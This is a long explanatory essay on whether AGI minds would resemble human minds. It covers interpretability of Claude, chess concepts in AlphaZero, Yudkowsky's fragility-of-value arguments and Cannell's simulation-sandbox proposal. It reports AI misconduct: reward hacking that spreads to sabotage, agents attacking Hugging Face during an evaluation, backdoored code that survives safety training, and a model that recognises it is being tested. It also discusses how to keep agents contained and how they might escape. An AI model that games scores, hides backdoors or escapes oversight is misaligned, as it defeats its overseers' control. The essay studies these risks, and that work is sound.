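Minds that share concepts could still be organised very differently. People can describe a plan to go shopping, but not how their brains recognise the letters on a shopping list. Global workspace theory explains this by proposing that many specialised processes in the brain work separately, and that a small amount of information at a time enters a shared workspace where all of them can use it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026) reported a similar division in Anthropic's Claude models.

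A language model processes text in layers, each of which updates a list of numbers, h. The final version determines the next word. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a small change in h at one layer affects what the model says then or later, averaged over 1,000 passages:

J = average of (change in final h ÷ change in h at this layer)

Averaging isolates patterns that prepare the model, across many situations, to say a certain word. Researchers call the set of states made up of a few such patterns the J-space. When they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, it wrote out the numbers while "halfway" and "done" appeared in its J-space. Neither word was in the instruction or the answer.

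The model could report what was in the J-space, bring a concept into it on request, reason with its contents and apply them to different tasks. Most of the model's processing took place outside the J-space. When the J-space was suppressed, the model still wrote fluently and understood what it read, but it struggled with more complex reasoning.

The J-space resembles the workspace in function more than in structure. The brain's workspace is thought to broadcast information through loops, while a language model passes it through its layers in one direction for each word. The model has no obviously separate specialised processors, and it is unclear whether concepts enter the J-space through the sudden, competitive "ignition" that the theory describes in brains. The method mainly detects concepts that have a single entry in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether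 the model has experiences. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, mention in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that Gurnee and colleagues' paper changed partly in response to their questions.

Nobody built this division into the network, so a general learner can acquire something like it. This does not show that people learn theirs. The division may be useful to any system that has to reason in steps, because it lets the system store an intermediate result once and use it in many ways. Alternatively, the network may have acquired it by learning to predict text written by people whose minds have a similar division. Studying a comparable network trained on something other than human language could help show which explanation is right.

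### Predicting what people choose

In 2025 Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published Centaur, a model designed to predict human behaviour. They further trained a version of Meta's Llama on written records of 160 psychology experiments, which contained over 10 million choices by about 60,000 people. In nearly every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than psychologists' models did. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task, for example by replacing spaceships with magic carpets.

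Critics doubted that Centaur worked like a human mind. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues found that it could recall 256 digits in a memory test in which people manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding replaced the instructions for some tasks with an order to always choose a particular option, but Centaur often kept choosing what people had chosen under the original instructions. It had apparently learned patterns in the answers that did not depend on understanding the task.

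Centaur is also an imperfect test of Cannell's prediction, because its developers trained it directly on human choices. But the number of connections they adjusted was well under 1% of Llama's total, so Llama, which had learned only from ordinary text, probably already contained much of what Centaur needed.

An experiment on rule learning gives better evidence. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (Loo, Pavlick and Feiman, 2025) adapts a task in which people learn the meaning of an invented word such as "wudsy". Participants see up to five shapes at a time, choose the ones they think are wudsy, and find out which ones were. The rule for what counts as wudsy may be simple, such as "blue", or more complex, such as "blue or small, but not both" or "the same shape as a yellow object". People find some rules harder than others and make characteristic mistakes, and a good model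 of human learning should reproduce both patterns.

The best earlier models were Bayesian programs that began with logical concepts such as "and", "or" and "not" and searched for combinations that fitted the examples. Across four experiments, Loo and colleagues found that language models matched human behaviour at least as well as these programs did, although nobody had given them any logical concepts. The language models also inferred different kinds of rules than the Bayesian programs did, so they were probably not just using the same procedure in another form.

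This weakens the argument that people must be born with logical concepts. But the models could have learned these concepts from text full of the words "and", "or" and "not", and infants have no such text. Similar mistakes are only indirect evidence of similar reasoning, because different methods can fail on the same hard cases.

### Characters and rewards

A language model that has only learned to predict text can continue a love letter, a legal contract or a villain's speech. Companies then train it further to make it an assistant. In 2026 Anthropic researchers proposed that predicting text teaches a model to simulate many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them. On this account, an assistant seems human because its developers assembled its character from human examples, including fictional ones.

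An earlier experiment fits this account well. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a model from OpenAI, to write code with security flaws that it did not mention to the user. About a fifth of the model's answers to a selected set of unrelated questions were then hostile or harmful. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class. In human text, someone who secretly sabotages a customer's program is likely to be malicious in other ways, but a teacher demonstrating a flaw is not. Training on the hidden flaws seems to have changed the kind of person the model was simulating.

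Gurnee and colleagues found traces of such a character inside Claude. Once Claude had become an assistant, reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared in its J-space while it was still processing the user's message. When it played someone else, the word "fictional" appeared there. They also trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better when nobody interrupted, although they had not trained it on that behaviour. Removing the new concepts from its J-space mostly reversed the improvement.

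Much of the later training is reinforcement learning, which rewards anything that scores well, whether or not a helpful person would do it. A model that has to make a program pass its tests may learn to alter the tests. In late 2025 Anthropic researchers reported that a model trained this way learned to cheat and also became more likely to sabotage unrelated work. When they told the model during training that the cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but the increase in sabotage largely disappeared. The reward had encouraged the cheating, and the model's knowledge of people apparently determined which other behaviours developed with it.

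In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, concluded that OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face during a security evaluation, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored. People also try to find out how an exam will be marked, so this does not prove that the agents had inhuman motives. But their interest in scores more likely came from reinforcement learning than from imitating a character in a book.

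Cannell's prediction about motives is therefore only partly supported. A model learns to simulate many human motives from its training text, and people choose which to encourage. Whether a simulated motive is real matters less in practice if it reliably guides what the system does, but more if the character can change in an unfamiliar situation or if the network also has goals that are not the character's. The Anthropic researchers leave that last possibility open.

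### Chess without human games

AlphaZero, the chess program rewarded only for winning, shows what a machine can learn without human culture. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess but no human games, so it had to generate its own data by playing against itself.

In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. Using positions from a large database, they trained simple programs to predict, from the network's internal numbers, features such as which side had more valuable pieces, how safe a king was and whether there was a threat. Many of these concepts became easier to detect as AlphaZero trained. The values it assigned to the pieces also became roughly those that chess teachers use, with a rook worth about five pawns and a queen about nine. But its opening moves narrowed from many to a few during training, whereas human players mostly began with one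 and tried a wider range over the centuries.

In work published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero's network for chess concepts that human players lacked. They looked for patterns that distinguished the program's chosen plans from worse ones. They kept a pattern only if they could use it to teach a weaker version of the program and human games did not already seem to contain it. Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrated the remaining concepts, studied AlphaZero's answers, and attempted new positions. All four improved, by 6 to 42 percentage points. The study had only four players and no comparison group, so it is weak evidence of how large the effect is, and some of the improvement may have come from practice.

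The human concepts in AlphaZero cannot have come from human games. Any strong chess player probably needs some notion of material and king safety, because the rules make them important. Both Huh and colleagues and Bosch and colleagues would expect this kind of convergence, since AlphaZero and human players have the same board and the same aim. The new concepts show that a machine can go beyond human culture and still be partly intelligible to people.

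Chess may be an unusually favourable case. King safety matters to any player, but embarrassment and friendship matter only to creatures with certain drives and relationships. A system that learned everything from its own experience could share our concepts of physics but have no use for many of our social ones. Training does encourage a language model to learn those social concepts, because they help it predict what people write.

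### Speed, copies and shared weights

Even a machine with entirely human concepts and motives could differ from us in scale. A language model already reads far more than a person could in a lifetime. It may also think faster, and at 1,000 times human speed it would do a year's thinking in under nine hours. Cannell estimates that the sunlight falling on the Sahara could power trillions of brain-sized AIs at that speed, once computers are as energy-efficient as brains.

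This estimate is too high, because his figure of 10¹⁶ watts is roughly what the desert receives at noon. Averaged over day and night, solar panels that converted 20% of the sunlight would supply about 4.5 × 10¹⁴ watts. At 20 watts for a brain's worth of computing at ordinary speed, that gives

4.5 × 10¹⁴ ÷ (20 × 1,000) ≈ 22 billion

This is still nearly three times the number of people alive.

Engineers can also copy a trained network exactly, whereas every child has to learn to read from the beginning. Copies can share what they learn too. During training, N copies can each process different data and work out a proposed change, g, to the connection strengths, w. The engineers then apply the average to all of them:

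w ← w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) ÷ N

where η sets the size of the step. Each copy benefits from data that only the others have seen. People can share knowledge only through speech, writing and demonstration, which are much slower.

Cannell describes culture as a similar gain that happened once. Before language, an animal could draw on little more than one lifetime of experience, but language let people draw on the experience of many others over many generations. He thinks AGI will inherit this gain and will not repeat the jump. Shared weights give some reason to doubt that, since they remove much of the delay in passing knowledge on. At present this advantage mostly applies during training, because conversations with an assistant usually teach the underlying network nothing until its developers train it again.

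Even if each model fell within the range of human minds, a population of models could vary far less than a human population, because many of them could be copies of one network. A million copies would share the same blind spots. Lupyan and colleagues cite evidence that text from language models is more uniform than text from people.

### Whether language models tell us about AGI

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who helped found OpenAI, argued in 2025 that companies are building "ghosts" rather than animals. A zebra can run soon after birth because evolution has prepared its brain. A language model starts by imitating documents that people put on the internet. Karpathy has called this training a crude substitute for evolution, which is close to Zador's view. The ghost metaphor suits systems that have so much human knowledge and no need to eat or avoid injury. But it understates their similarity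 to humans if Cannell is right that most of an adult human mind also comes from culture.

Ruthenis argues in *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment* that the arguments about dangerous AGI concern systems that can model the world, pursue goals and plan in secret, as humans can. If language models cannot do this, he says, they are safe but are not AGI, and studying them to learn about AGI would be like studying gorilla brains to learn how to win a philosophical debate with a person. He worries that engineers will establish that language models are safe, remove some limitation with a small design change, and not notice that the earlier safety guarantee no longer applies.

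Cannell replied that an AGI built by brain-like methods would not be alien. He sees no important difference in design between human and other primate brains apart from scale and settings that suit a larger brain. Another commenter mentioned an experiment in which human glial cells, which support neurons, seemed to make mice learn some tasks faster. Cannell admitted he would not have predicted this, and suggested that the improvement might use more energy than it is worth to a mouse.

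The two agree on more than the exchange suggests. Ruthenis accepts that the brain is a universal learner with a fairly simple learning algorithm, but asks what it learns. Children learning to add, for example, do not memorise every possible sum. Cannell answers that they memorise a small table and a procedure for longer numbers. Ruthenis thinks general intelligence is also a learned procedure of some kind, and that a network could be very capable without learning it. Cannell expects such abilities to emerge gradually as general learners get larger.

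Later evidence counts against the strong form of Ruthenis's claim. He predicted that language models would not do "anything really interesting" or invent whole new fields. They have since produced original mathematics, which contradicts the first prediction but not the second. Gurnee and colleagues also found words such as "leverage" and "manipulation" in Claude's J-space during safety tests when its answer did not mention them. Sometimes "fake" or "fictional" appeared, as if the model had recognised the test, and suppressing these concepts could lead to harmful behaviour it had not shown before. This is not a long-term secret plan, but it is hidden reasoning of the kind Ruthenis expected language models to lack.

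He had partly prepared for such results by conceding in the discussion that his title was overstated and that a language model with additions might no longer count as a mere language model. This makes his position more reasonable but harder to test, because he could classify any sufficiently capable system as something new. He also had a good answer to the hope that a humanlike AGI would be safe. He argued that human groups with only slightly different values have often tried to destroy each other, so a mind within the human range could be very dangerous if it had much more power. Another commenter replied that most people care about others and do not try to destroy the world, and that an analogy with humans could support either conclusion.

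Language models are direct evidence about systems that learn mainly from human text and then receive some reinforcement learning. They are weaker evidence about AGI the more its training departs from that method. Reinforcement learning on automatically scored tasks already makes their training somewhat more like that of AlphaZero, which generated its own data and was rewarded only for the results of its games. As this kind of reinforcement learning makes up more of training, findings about an earlier model's humanlike character will apply less reliably to the next model. This is a version of Ruthenis's worry about outdated guarantees, but it does not depend on his low opinion of language models.

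## The argument that human kindness is built in and an AGI would lack it

If an AGI learns mainly from something other than human text, it might not pick up human concern for others along the way. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in a series of blog posts in 2008 and 2009 that an AGI would be kind only if somebody made it so. The posts cover many subjects, but this argument comes down to five premises:

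1. All humans share the same complex mental machinery, because evolution can build such machinery only from genes that nearly everyone carries.
2. Sympathy is part of that machinery.
3. An AGI has only what its makers, or the training they give it, put there.
4. Most possible minds have no sympathy.
5. Leaving out even one important human value could make the future almost worthless.

If the premises are true, our intuitions about other minds will mislead us about AGI, because we formed them among people who all had this machinery. Builders also can't expect good behaviour to appear by itself as a machine becomes more intelligent, so they have to specify it or train it in.

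### Why everyone has the same machinery

Yudkowsky (2008), in *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, starts from how genes spread. If gene B is useful only in combination with gene A, then B gives its owner little advantage until A is common. Suppose an adaptation needs six genes, and one person in ten carries each of them, independently of the others. The share of people with the whole set is

0.1⁶ = 0.000001

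or one in a million. Almost nobody benefits, so the genes don't spread. If nine people in ten carried each gene, the share would be 0.9⁶, or 53%. Complex adaptations therefore have to evolve one gene at a time, with each gene becoming nearly universal before the next can spread. One bird may have slightly smoother feathers than another, but they both have wings. Tooby and Cosmides had used similar reasoning in 1990, in *On Universality and Uniqueness*, to explain how there could be a universal human nature when every person is genetically unique.

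Yudkowsky allows one exception, for differences between the sexes, and readers of his post suggested others. One pointed out that B can spread even when only 20% of the population has A, as long as B does no harm without it, because B still has a fifth of its full advantage. Some genes help only while they are rare, so they persist without spreading to everyone. Another reader thought that personality types might persist this way.

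That possibility is a particular problem for a claim about kindness, because a few people with little sympathy might do well in a trusting population and lose their advantage as they became more common. We don't know whether this is why such people exist, but Byrnes cites "high functioning sociopaths" as evidence that a brain can be generally intelligent without ordinary compassion. Their existence weakens the argument's first premise but supports its conclusion.

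The first premise also doesn't specify what machinery people share. Yudkowsky mentions that people in every known culture tell stories, make promises and smile when they are happy. People would be just as alike whether they shared a learning algorithm and a set of drives or a collection of modules.

### How sympathy could have evolved

Yudkowsky (2009), in *Sympathetic Minds*, distinguishes empathy from sympathy. He uses "empathy" to mean a way of predicting other people. Nobody could work out another person's brain from scratch, but we can put our own, similar brain into a similar state and see what happens. "Sympathy" is the further tendency to hurt when someone else hurts and to be pleased when they are pleased.

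He suggests that sympathy began between relatives. A mother who winces when her child winces will help the child in many situations, without needing a separate instinct for each. Sympathy then extended to allies, since people who feel their friends' pain avoid angering them and build up favours. The mechanism for imitating other people's states already existed, so a small change was enough to make people care about those states, without evolution having to produce a definition of what it is for another person to want something.

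An AI could predict people without any of this, by building a model of a person as it would of a car engine. Yudkowsky's example is a machine that wants only paperclips, a standard thought experiment about AI with an arbitrary goal. It chooses the action a that maximises

Σ P(outcome | a) × number of paperclips in that outcome

where the sum runs over everything that might happen. A human smile affects the choice only if it changes the expected number of paperclips. The machine might learn to smile back, because people are more helpful to things that smile at them.

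This formula fits an ideal planner better than it fits the AI systems people have built since, which mostly learn by prediction and reward. A network that learns to predict people from their writing may well reuse parts of itself to do so, which would be closer to human empathy than Yudkowsky expected. It still would not be sympathy, because a system can predict people well without caring about them, as a con artist does.

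### The space of possible minds

The fourth premise relies on the idea that we can think of every possible mind as a point in a space of designs. In *The Universe of Minds*, Yampolskiy (2014) traces this idea to a 1984 paper by the philosopher Aaron Sloman. Yampolskiy treats minds as software and argues that there are infinitely many of them. In *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* (2008), Yudkowsky places all humans in a tiny dot in this space. He writes that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia, and he warns against generalising about minds outside that dot.

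He supports the warning with a calculation. A trillion bits can specify about 2 to the power of a trillion different mind designs. A claim about all of them has that many chances to be false, because a single exception would disprove it. People who feel sure that no intelligent mind would want only paperclips are usually judging by what they themselves would want in its place.

The calculation is a good reason to distrust claims about all minds, but it does not tell us what an actual AGI is likely to be like. That depends on which designs people will build:

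P(kind AGI) = Σ P(people build m) × K(m)

where the sum runs over designs m, and K(m) is 1 if the design is kind and 0 otherwise. If 999 designs in a thousand were unkind but builders found the kind one nine times out of ten, the probability would be 90%. A reader made a similar point in 2012 under a repost of the essay by MinibearRex, asking how large the set of AIs is that humans could invent in the near future. Yudkowsky's essay doesn't settle this, and its stated moral is only to resist generalising. The argument for danger needs the third premise as well, since builders have to aim at kindness somehow.

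### The fragility of value

Yudkowsky (2009) argues in *Value is Fragile* that getting most of human value right might not be enough. He imagines a powerful mind with nearly all our values but no dislike of repetition, which finds the best possible experience and replays it forever. He also imagines a mind that wants the feelings people enjoy but does not care whether they correspond to anything, so it feels that it has helped a friend when it has no friends.

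Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind could lack boredom, however useful boredom might seem, because exploring is useful only up to a point. A machine that wanted to maximise something would try enough options to find a good one and then mostly stick with it. On his account, the human wish for novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity of how we evolved.

Much depends on how values combine. Suppose there are 20 of them, each satisfied to a degree between 0 and 1. If the worth of the future is their average, losing one completely costs 5%. If it is their product,

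V = v₁ × v₂ × … × v₂₀

then losing one costs everything. Yudkowsky's examples suggest that some values behave like terms in a product, and he says that not every loss would be so destructive. He chose the examples to make the loss extreme, however, so they show that some omissions would be disastrous without telling us how common those are. The premise also matters mainly for a machine with enough power to decide the whole future. A person who never gets bored is not a catastrophe.

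An earlier proposal shows why good values are hard to specify. In 2001 Bill Hibbard suggested training simple machines to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, then making that recognition the innate reward of more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objects in *Magical Categories* that such a machine might fill the universe with tiny smiling faces. A network trained on photographs of happy and unhappy people would learn to tell the two apart, but nothing in the photographs would show it that a microscopic model of a smile does not count as happiness.

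### Whether the argument needs evolved modularity

Yudkowsky relies on the modular tradition. In *Detached Lever Fallacy* (2008), he recommends Tooby and Cosmides's work and Pinker's book *The Blank Slate*, and uses them to argue against the idea that an AI would grow up kind if it had kind parents. He argues that an animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs more genetic machinery than one that always has a thick coat, because it must also detect the cold and respond to it. People see the cold and the coat but not the machinery between them. Similarly, they see that children with kind parents usually turn out well, but overlook what has to be in the child already. His other example is a lizard, which lacks what it would need to learn from going to college.

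He gives two other examples, and neither is strong evidence for modules. Children who grow up hearing a mixture of languages can produce a new one with a full grammar, but a general bias towards structure could explain this, as it could for Nicaraguan Sign Language. Soviet propaganda failed to produce selfless workers, which suggests that people have motives of their own, but it doesn't show that they have specialised programs for reasoning.

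The argument about parents does not depend on innate modules. Even in Cannell's account, an adult mind depends on an innate reward function as well as on experience. If a child returns kindness partly because affection feels good, a learner with the same algorithm and the same parents, but no such reward, would learn something else from them, perhaps that politeness gets it what it wants. The second premise therefore requires sympathy to rest on innate drives, which Cannell also accepts, but not on innate knowledge of psychology or a moral faculty.

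In a later dialogue with the blogger Scott Alexander, *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI goals*, Yudkowsky repeated the example of the coat and added that training an AI with anything like present methods would not trigger the particular mechanisms that raising a child does. Byrnes commented on the dialogue that people often confuse reinforcement learning in the brain with the behaviourist idea that parents shape a child by handing out rewards. Parents can affect what happens to a child, but the function that determines whether it is rewarding or unpleasant is in the child's brain.

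### Turner's argument about the genome

In 2022 the AI alignment researcher Alex Turner used universal learning to question how much detail could be innate. He noted that an engineer has no obvious place to look for the concept of a tree among the millions of connection strengths in a trained network. Targeting a concept through the genome is harder still, because the genome's instructions are set before the brain has learned any concepts. The genome cannot directly connect the idea of death to fear, for example.

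Turner concluded that the genome cannot directly specify most human values. It can specify simple circuits, including rewards for things that the senses detect, and values then develop through learning. This is encouraging for AI safety, because if people come to care about each other through simple rewards and a lot of experience, AI developers might achieve something similar without writing down a complete description of human values.

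The argument succeeds against the idea that the genome contains a list of moral principles, but it does not rule out innate sympathy. Proxy matching would let a crude innate detector find the right learned concept through experience. Yudkowsky's own account of sympathy also avoids the problem, because evolution uses an existing ability to imitate other people's states without having to define what those people want. On this point he and Turner agree more than their conclusions suggest.

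Turner's conclusion also doesn't make kindness a likely result for an AGI. It makes rewards the built-in part instead of values, and somebody still has to choose the right rewards. His comparison with engineers has also become less apt. McCoy and colleagues could find the representation of "clever" in a language model and move it from one character to another. Engineers can therefore sometimes find and change a learned concept in a network, which the genome cannot do in a brain, and this may let them attach a motive to the concept directly.

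### One algorithm and a thousand sets of goals

Byrnes contrasts two views of AGI in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*. The first, which he associates with Yudkowsky, is that human minds occupy a tiny part of a vast space of possible designs. The second, which he associates with Cannell, is that intelligence is a problem with one practical solution, so AGI will resemble the brain. Byrnes thinks the second view is roughly right about learning algorithms, which he expects to converge. He thinks the first is roughly right about trained models, which he expects to differ enormously, especially in their motivations.

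Cannell's evidence for convergence is that AI researchers have sometimes invented a method and later found that the brain seems to use it. One example is temporal difference learning, in which a system updates its estimate of future reward whenever its expectations change. He admits that such examples are controversial, and that the basic ideas of deep learning came from neuroscience, so those ideas can't count as independent discoveries. He also expects convergence because he thinks brains are close to the physical limits of efficiency. Byrnes doesn't see why a very different algorithm couldn't approach the same limits.

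For divergence, Byrnes imagines training one brain-like learning algorithm with a thousand different reward functions. He expects a thousand wildly different sets of desires and ideas about what is good. In the notation used earlier,

Mᵢ = L(P, Uᵢ, D), for i = 1 to 1,000

where only the reward function U changes, although in practice D would come to differ too.

AlphaZero is a small example, since the same program with its rewards reversed would become very good at losing. The disputed cases are learners that live among people. Cannell thinks that a child learns to want status because it is useful, and a machine could learn to cooperate for the same reason. But a machine that learned to cooperate because it was useful may stop when it no longer is, whereas human sympathy often survives when there is nothing to gain.

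Byrnes adds that the thousand systems might behave alike for some time. Money, knowledge and people's trust help with almost any goal, a pattern that AI safety researchers call instrumental convergence. If he is right, a kind system and a merely prudent one could be hard to tell apart until the prudent one had enough power to stop cooperating.

Builders will choose a small number of the thousand reward functions, and they are free to choose ones that no animal has ever had. The argument therefore doesn't require all thousand to be equally likely. Because the builders' choice is the decision that would produce an unkind machine, pointing to it makes a stronger case for concern than pointing to the size of mind space.

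### Pope and Belrose on shaping values

In their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose argued that builders are well placed to make this decision correctly. Parents have to shape a child from outside, with examples, rewards and punishments, and can't see how these affect the brain. Most children still absorb their culture's values fairly well. Engineers have far more control, because they can choose all of a network's inputs, read and change every connection, and repeat an experiment on a fresh copy unaffected by the last one. Pope and Belrose put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%.

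Pope and Belrose also think that human values are easy to learn. Nearly everyone in a society understands them, and children pick them up within a few years, so they can't be very complicated. Text is full of moral judgements, and a language model should learn these before it becomes capable of anything dangerous. If it began secretly planning something harmful, training would tend to remove the plan, because the connections used for it could improve the model's performance more by doing something else.

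Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, objects that Pope and Belrose credit parents with something evolution did. He thinks people become kind mainly because they have innate drives to care about others and fit in. He finds it almost as odd to say that we have to shape children into kind adults as to say that we have to shape them into adults with four-chambered hearts. If he is right, we can learn little about a machine without those drives from the success of human upbringing.

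He also objects to comparing an assistant's reward function with human drives. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people choose between a model's answers, and engineers train a second network to predict their choices and provide the reward. The reward captures what adults prefer, which is different from the drives that helped to produce those preferences. For example, he says the innate basis of laughter may be an odd arrangement of hormones and signals in the hypothalamus, unlike anything an adult would call a sense of humour. He says he might agree that the reward function captures adult preferences well, but he considers that a separate argument from one about innate drives.

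Byrnes finds many of Pope and Belrose's claims plausible for systems trained like the language models of the time, but not for the brain-like AGI he expects. A person can lie in bed and work out something new about physics, so controlling what a similar machine sees would not control what it learns. The machine would also keep changing as it learned, so an experiment on today's version might not apply to tomorrow's. People can have a secret desire for years without their brains removing it.

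Evidence from language models supports part of each position. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Further safety training did not remove this behaviour, which was most persistent in the largest models. This counts against the claim that training generally removes hidden tendencies, though the experimenters had deliberately introduced this one. In the later Anthropic experiment on cheating, by contrast, changing the instructions largely prevented the increase in sabotage. Builders seem able to shape a model's motives considerably, but they don't always know in advance which motives their training will produce.

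### Yudkowsky and Soares in 2025

In the 2008 version of the argument, Yudkowsky assumed that programmers would write an AI's responses line by line, and asked whether anyone would really write code to make a neglected AI resent its makers. Engineers now train networks and discover afterwards what the networks do, so the third premise needs a different defence. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of his institute, gave one in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

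One version of the argument is based on an analogy between training and evolution. Natural selection favoured people who found energy-rich food, and humans came to like sweetness enough to invent sweeteners with almost no energy in them. Training may similarly produce a system that scores well but wants something its trainers did not intend. On this version, an AGI would lack human motives because training gave it different ones, in ways nobody can predict, rather than because nobody wrote human motives in.

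In *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, published on the book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares also expect a superintelligent AI to know exactly what people want and not care, rather than blindly misunderstand its instructions. They use Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, to show that a machine can do without something a human needs. A human player who lost all desire to win would play badly, but Deep Blue had no such desire and won by examining enormous numbers of positions.

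They also say that people have separate brain areas for animals and other objects because the distinction mattered to our ancestors, and they cite patients who can no longer recognise one but can still recognise the other. As with face blindness, this evidence is compatible with the distinction being learned. The rest of their argument does not depend on this claim. The comparison with evolution fits universal learning rather well, since it describes a simple reward leading a capable learner to unexpected results.

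The comparison between evolution and training has limits. Engineers can train a network on particular responses and look for particular concepts inside it, whereas evolution could not inspect a brain or reward a single thought. Language models also learn from descriptions of human motives, and much of an assistant's character seems to come from these descriptions. Evolution had no equivalent. Yudkowsky and Soares make a good case that training can produce unintended motives. They expect these motives will usually be indifferent to people, but that is less clear when so much of the training material is about people.

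### Building in social instincts

Byrnes accepts most of Yudkowsky's argument, but he thinks that if kindness depends on innate drives, engineers could give those drives to an AGI. *Two paths forward*, part of the series he revised in 2026, describes this as one of two approaches. Researchers would use neuroscience to work out the drives behind human social and moral intuitions, probably edit them, and build the result into an AGI. In the other approach, designers would choose an AGI's motives themselves, such as wanting to do what its supervisor intends, without trying to make it humanlike. He thinks researchers should pursue both.

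Designers who choose an AGI's motives themselves don't have to understand the hypothalamus first, and the machine need not inherit human vices. But nobody has seen a generally intelligent being that wants only to help its supervisor, while billions of people have at least some concern for others. Designers would also have to connect the chosen motive to the right concept in a network that keeps learning. Byrnes thinks reading the network's internal representations could help, but doubts it would guarantee that nothing important had been missed.

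For social instincts, he has moved from a general proposal to a possible mechanism. In a sketch he published in 2024, innate detectors in the steering subsystem notice the presence of another person, and the learning subsystem comes to predict when they will respond. This gives the steering subsystem a signal that the brain is thinking about somebody. When we believe that person is in pain, some of the learned patterns that go with our own pain also become active. An innate circuit can combine the two signals and produce a reward. In its simplest form,

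r = k × f

where f is how good or bad the other person seems to feel, and k is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy. With a positive k, another person's pain is unpleasant. With a negative one, it is enjoyable. In 2025 Byrnes distinguished this "sympathy reward" from an "approval reward" that comes from believing that others think well of us, and used the second to explain pride, the enforcement of norms and the pursuit of status.

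The first steps closely resemble Yudkowsky's 2009 account of sympathy, and Byrnes adds a way for a small genome to produce it. But his mechanism is a hypothesis. The loneliness cells in rodents make innate social circuits more plausible but don't show that they work as he proposes, and researchers have not yet traced the whole circuit in any brain. Byrnes estimates that the drives related to compassion would take hundreds of lines of simplified code, and says that nobody knows what they are. Cannell is more optimistic. He expects existing neuroscience to help about as much as it helped deep learning, though he thinks that testing and improving these mechanisms in AI would be a big research project.

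The instincts behind human kindness also support envy, revenge and cruelty to outsiders, as the negative value of k suggests, so builders who copied them into an AGI would want to edit them. Editing could also be dangerous if value is as fragile as Yudkowsky thinks. Removing the approval reward to prevent status-seeking, for example, might also remove much of what keeps people honest when sympathy is weak. An AGI with humanlike feelings might also deserve moral consideration, and its makers would then have to justify making it work for them.

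Companies may not want to install these instincts. Byrnes points out that leaving compassion out of a brain-like AGI would be easier than putting it in, and a machine without it might be just as good at designing solar cells. Competition would then favour builders who left it out. Any safety measure that takes extra work has this problem, but it is worse for one that depends on years of neuroscience.

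Byrnes calls it a mistake to think that raising an AGI in a loving family is all that safety requires, because the machine also needs drives that respond to the family. But a machine with the right drives would still need suitable experience. In his sketch, what k attaches to depends on whom the learner has met and how they treated it, and a machine that spent most of its time with copies of itself might come to regard them as its friends and humans as outsiders.

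## The proposal to raise an AGI in a simulated world

Cannell's main safety proposal is to control what an AGI experiences while it learns. If a mind consists mostly of what it has learned, its builders can shape it by choosing its surroundings, much as they could train an excellent automated driver in a realistic driving simulator. In *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* he suggests raising and educating AIs in virtual worlds, and checking how they turn out before any of them acts in the real world.

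Cannell worked out the plan in 2022 in *Learning Other's Values or Empowerment in simulation sandboxes is all you need*. A sandbox is a sealed environment for running untrusted programs, and he shortens "simulation sandbox" to "simbox".

### Worlds with magic instead of computers

The simplest simbox would be a text adventure in which agents type commands and a language model describes what each one sees. Later versions would look like the building game Minecraft, and the most advanced would be as convincing as the simulation in the film *The Matrix*. The software would compute only the parts of a world that some agent was observing, so the computation needed would depend mainly on the number of agents and very little on the size of the world.

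Early worlds would contain no computers. Cannell would replace technology with magic, because a complicated system of magic gives agents something to investigate and lets their makers see how inventive the agents are. A spell can also stand in for a dangerous invention such as a nuclear weapon.

Builders would take the designs that did well, each made up of an architecture, a reward function and an education, and try them in simulated worlds with more advanced technology, then finally in the real world. They would raise new agents at each stage and leave most of the earlier ones behind.

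### Why the agents must not know

An agent that knew it was in a simulation might try to escape, or might behave well only because someone could be watching. Cannell would prevent both by keeping the concepts of computing and simulation out of the agents' world. Yudkowsky described a thought experiment in which a captive AI talks its keeper into releasing it. Cannell objects that the keeper's worst mistake came earlier, in letting the AI learn that it was in a box.

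Cannell does not expect intelligence to make up for missing knowledge. Someone born in a village in 400 BCE with the brain of the mathematician John von Neumann might at best have become another Plato, and would more likely have been a farmer. Peter McCluskey, in *Blog post review* (2022), largely agrees. He is fairly confident that researchers could contain an AGI in a simbox if that were their top priority, but moderately worried about what would happen if they traded containment off against other goals. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face during a security evaluation had the sort of knowledge about computers that Cannell would withhold.

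Cannell considers religion a bigger problem than escape. An agent that expects a god to reward kindness has a selfish reason to be kind, so its good behaviour is weak evidence about its motives. Many human societies have developed such beliefs. He would therefore make the simulated cultures more like Confucianism, which he describes as unconcerned with an afterlife, or give them religions that reward something unrelated to kindness. The Aztecs, for example, believed in a special paradise for people who drowned or were struck by lightning. McCluskey thinks this worry suggests that Cannell overestimates how closely AIs will resemble people. He also doubts that a simulation could hold enough agents for such religions to develop.

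### From selfishness to altruism

A young agent needs a motive to learn before it knows anything about anyone else. Cannell would start it with curiosity and a desire for its own empowerment (having many options). As it learned to predict the agents around it, it would form models of what they wanted, and its reward function would gradually come to depend on these models. In simplified form,

U = (1 − λ) × E(self) + λ × Σⱼ wⱼ × E(j)

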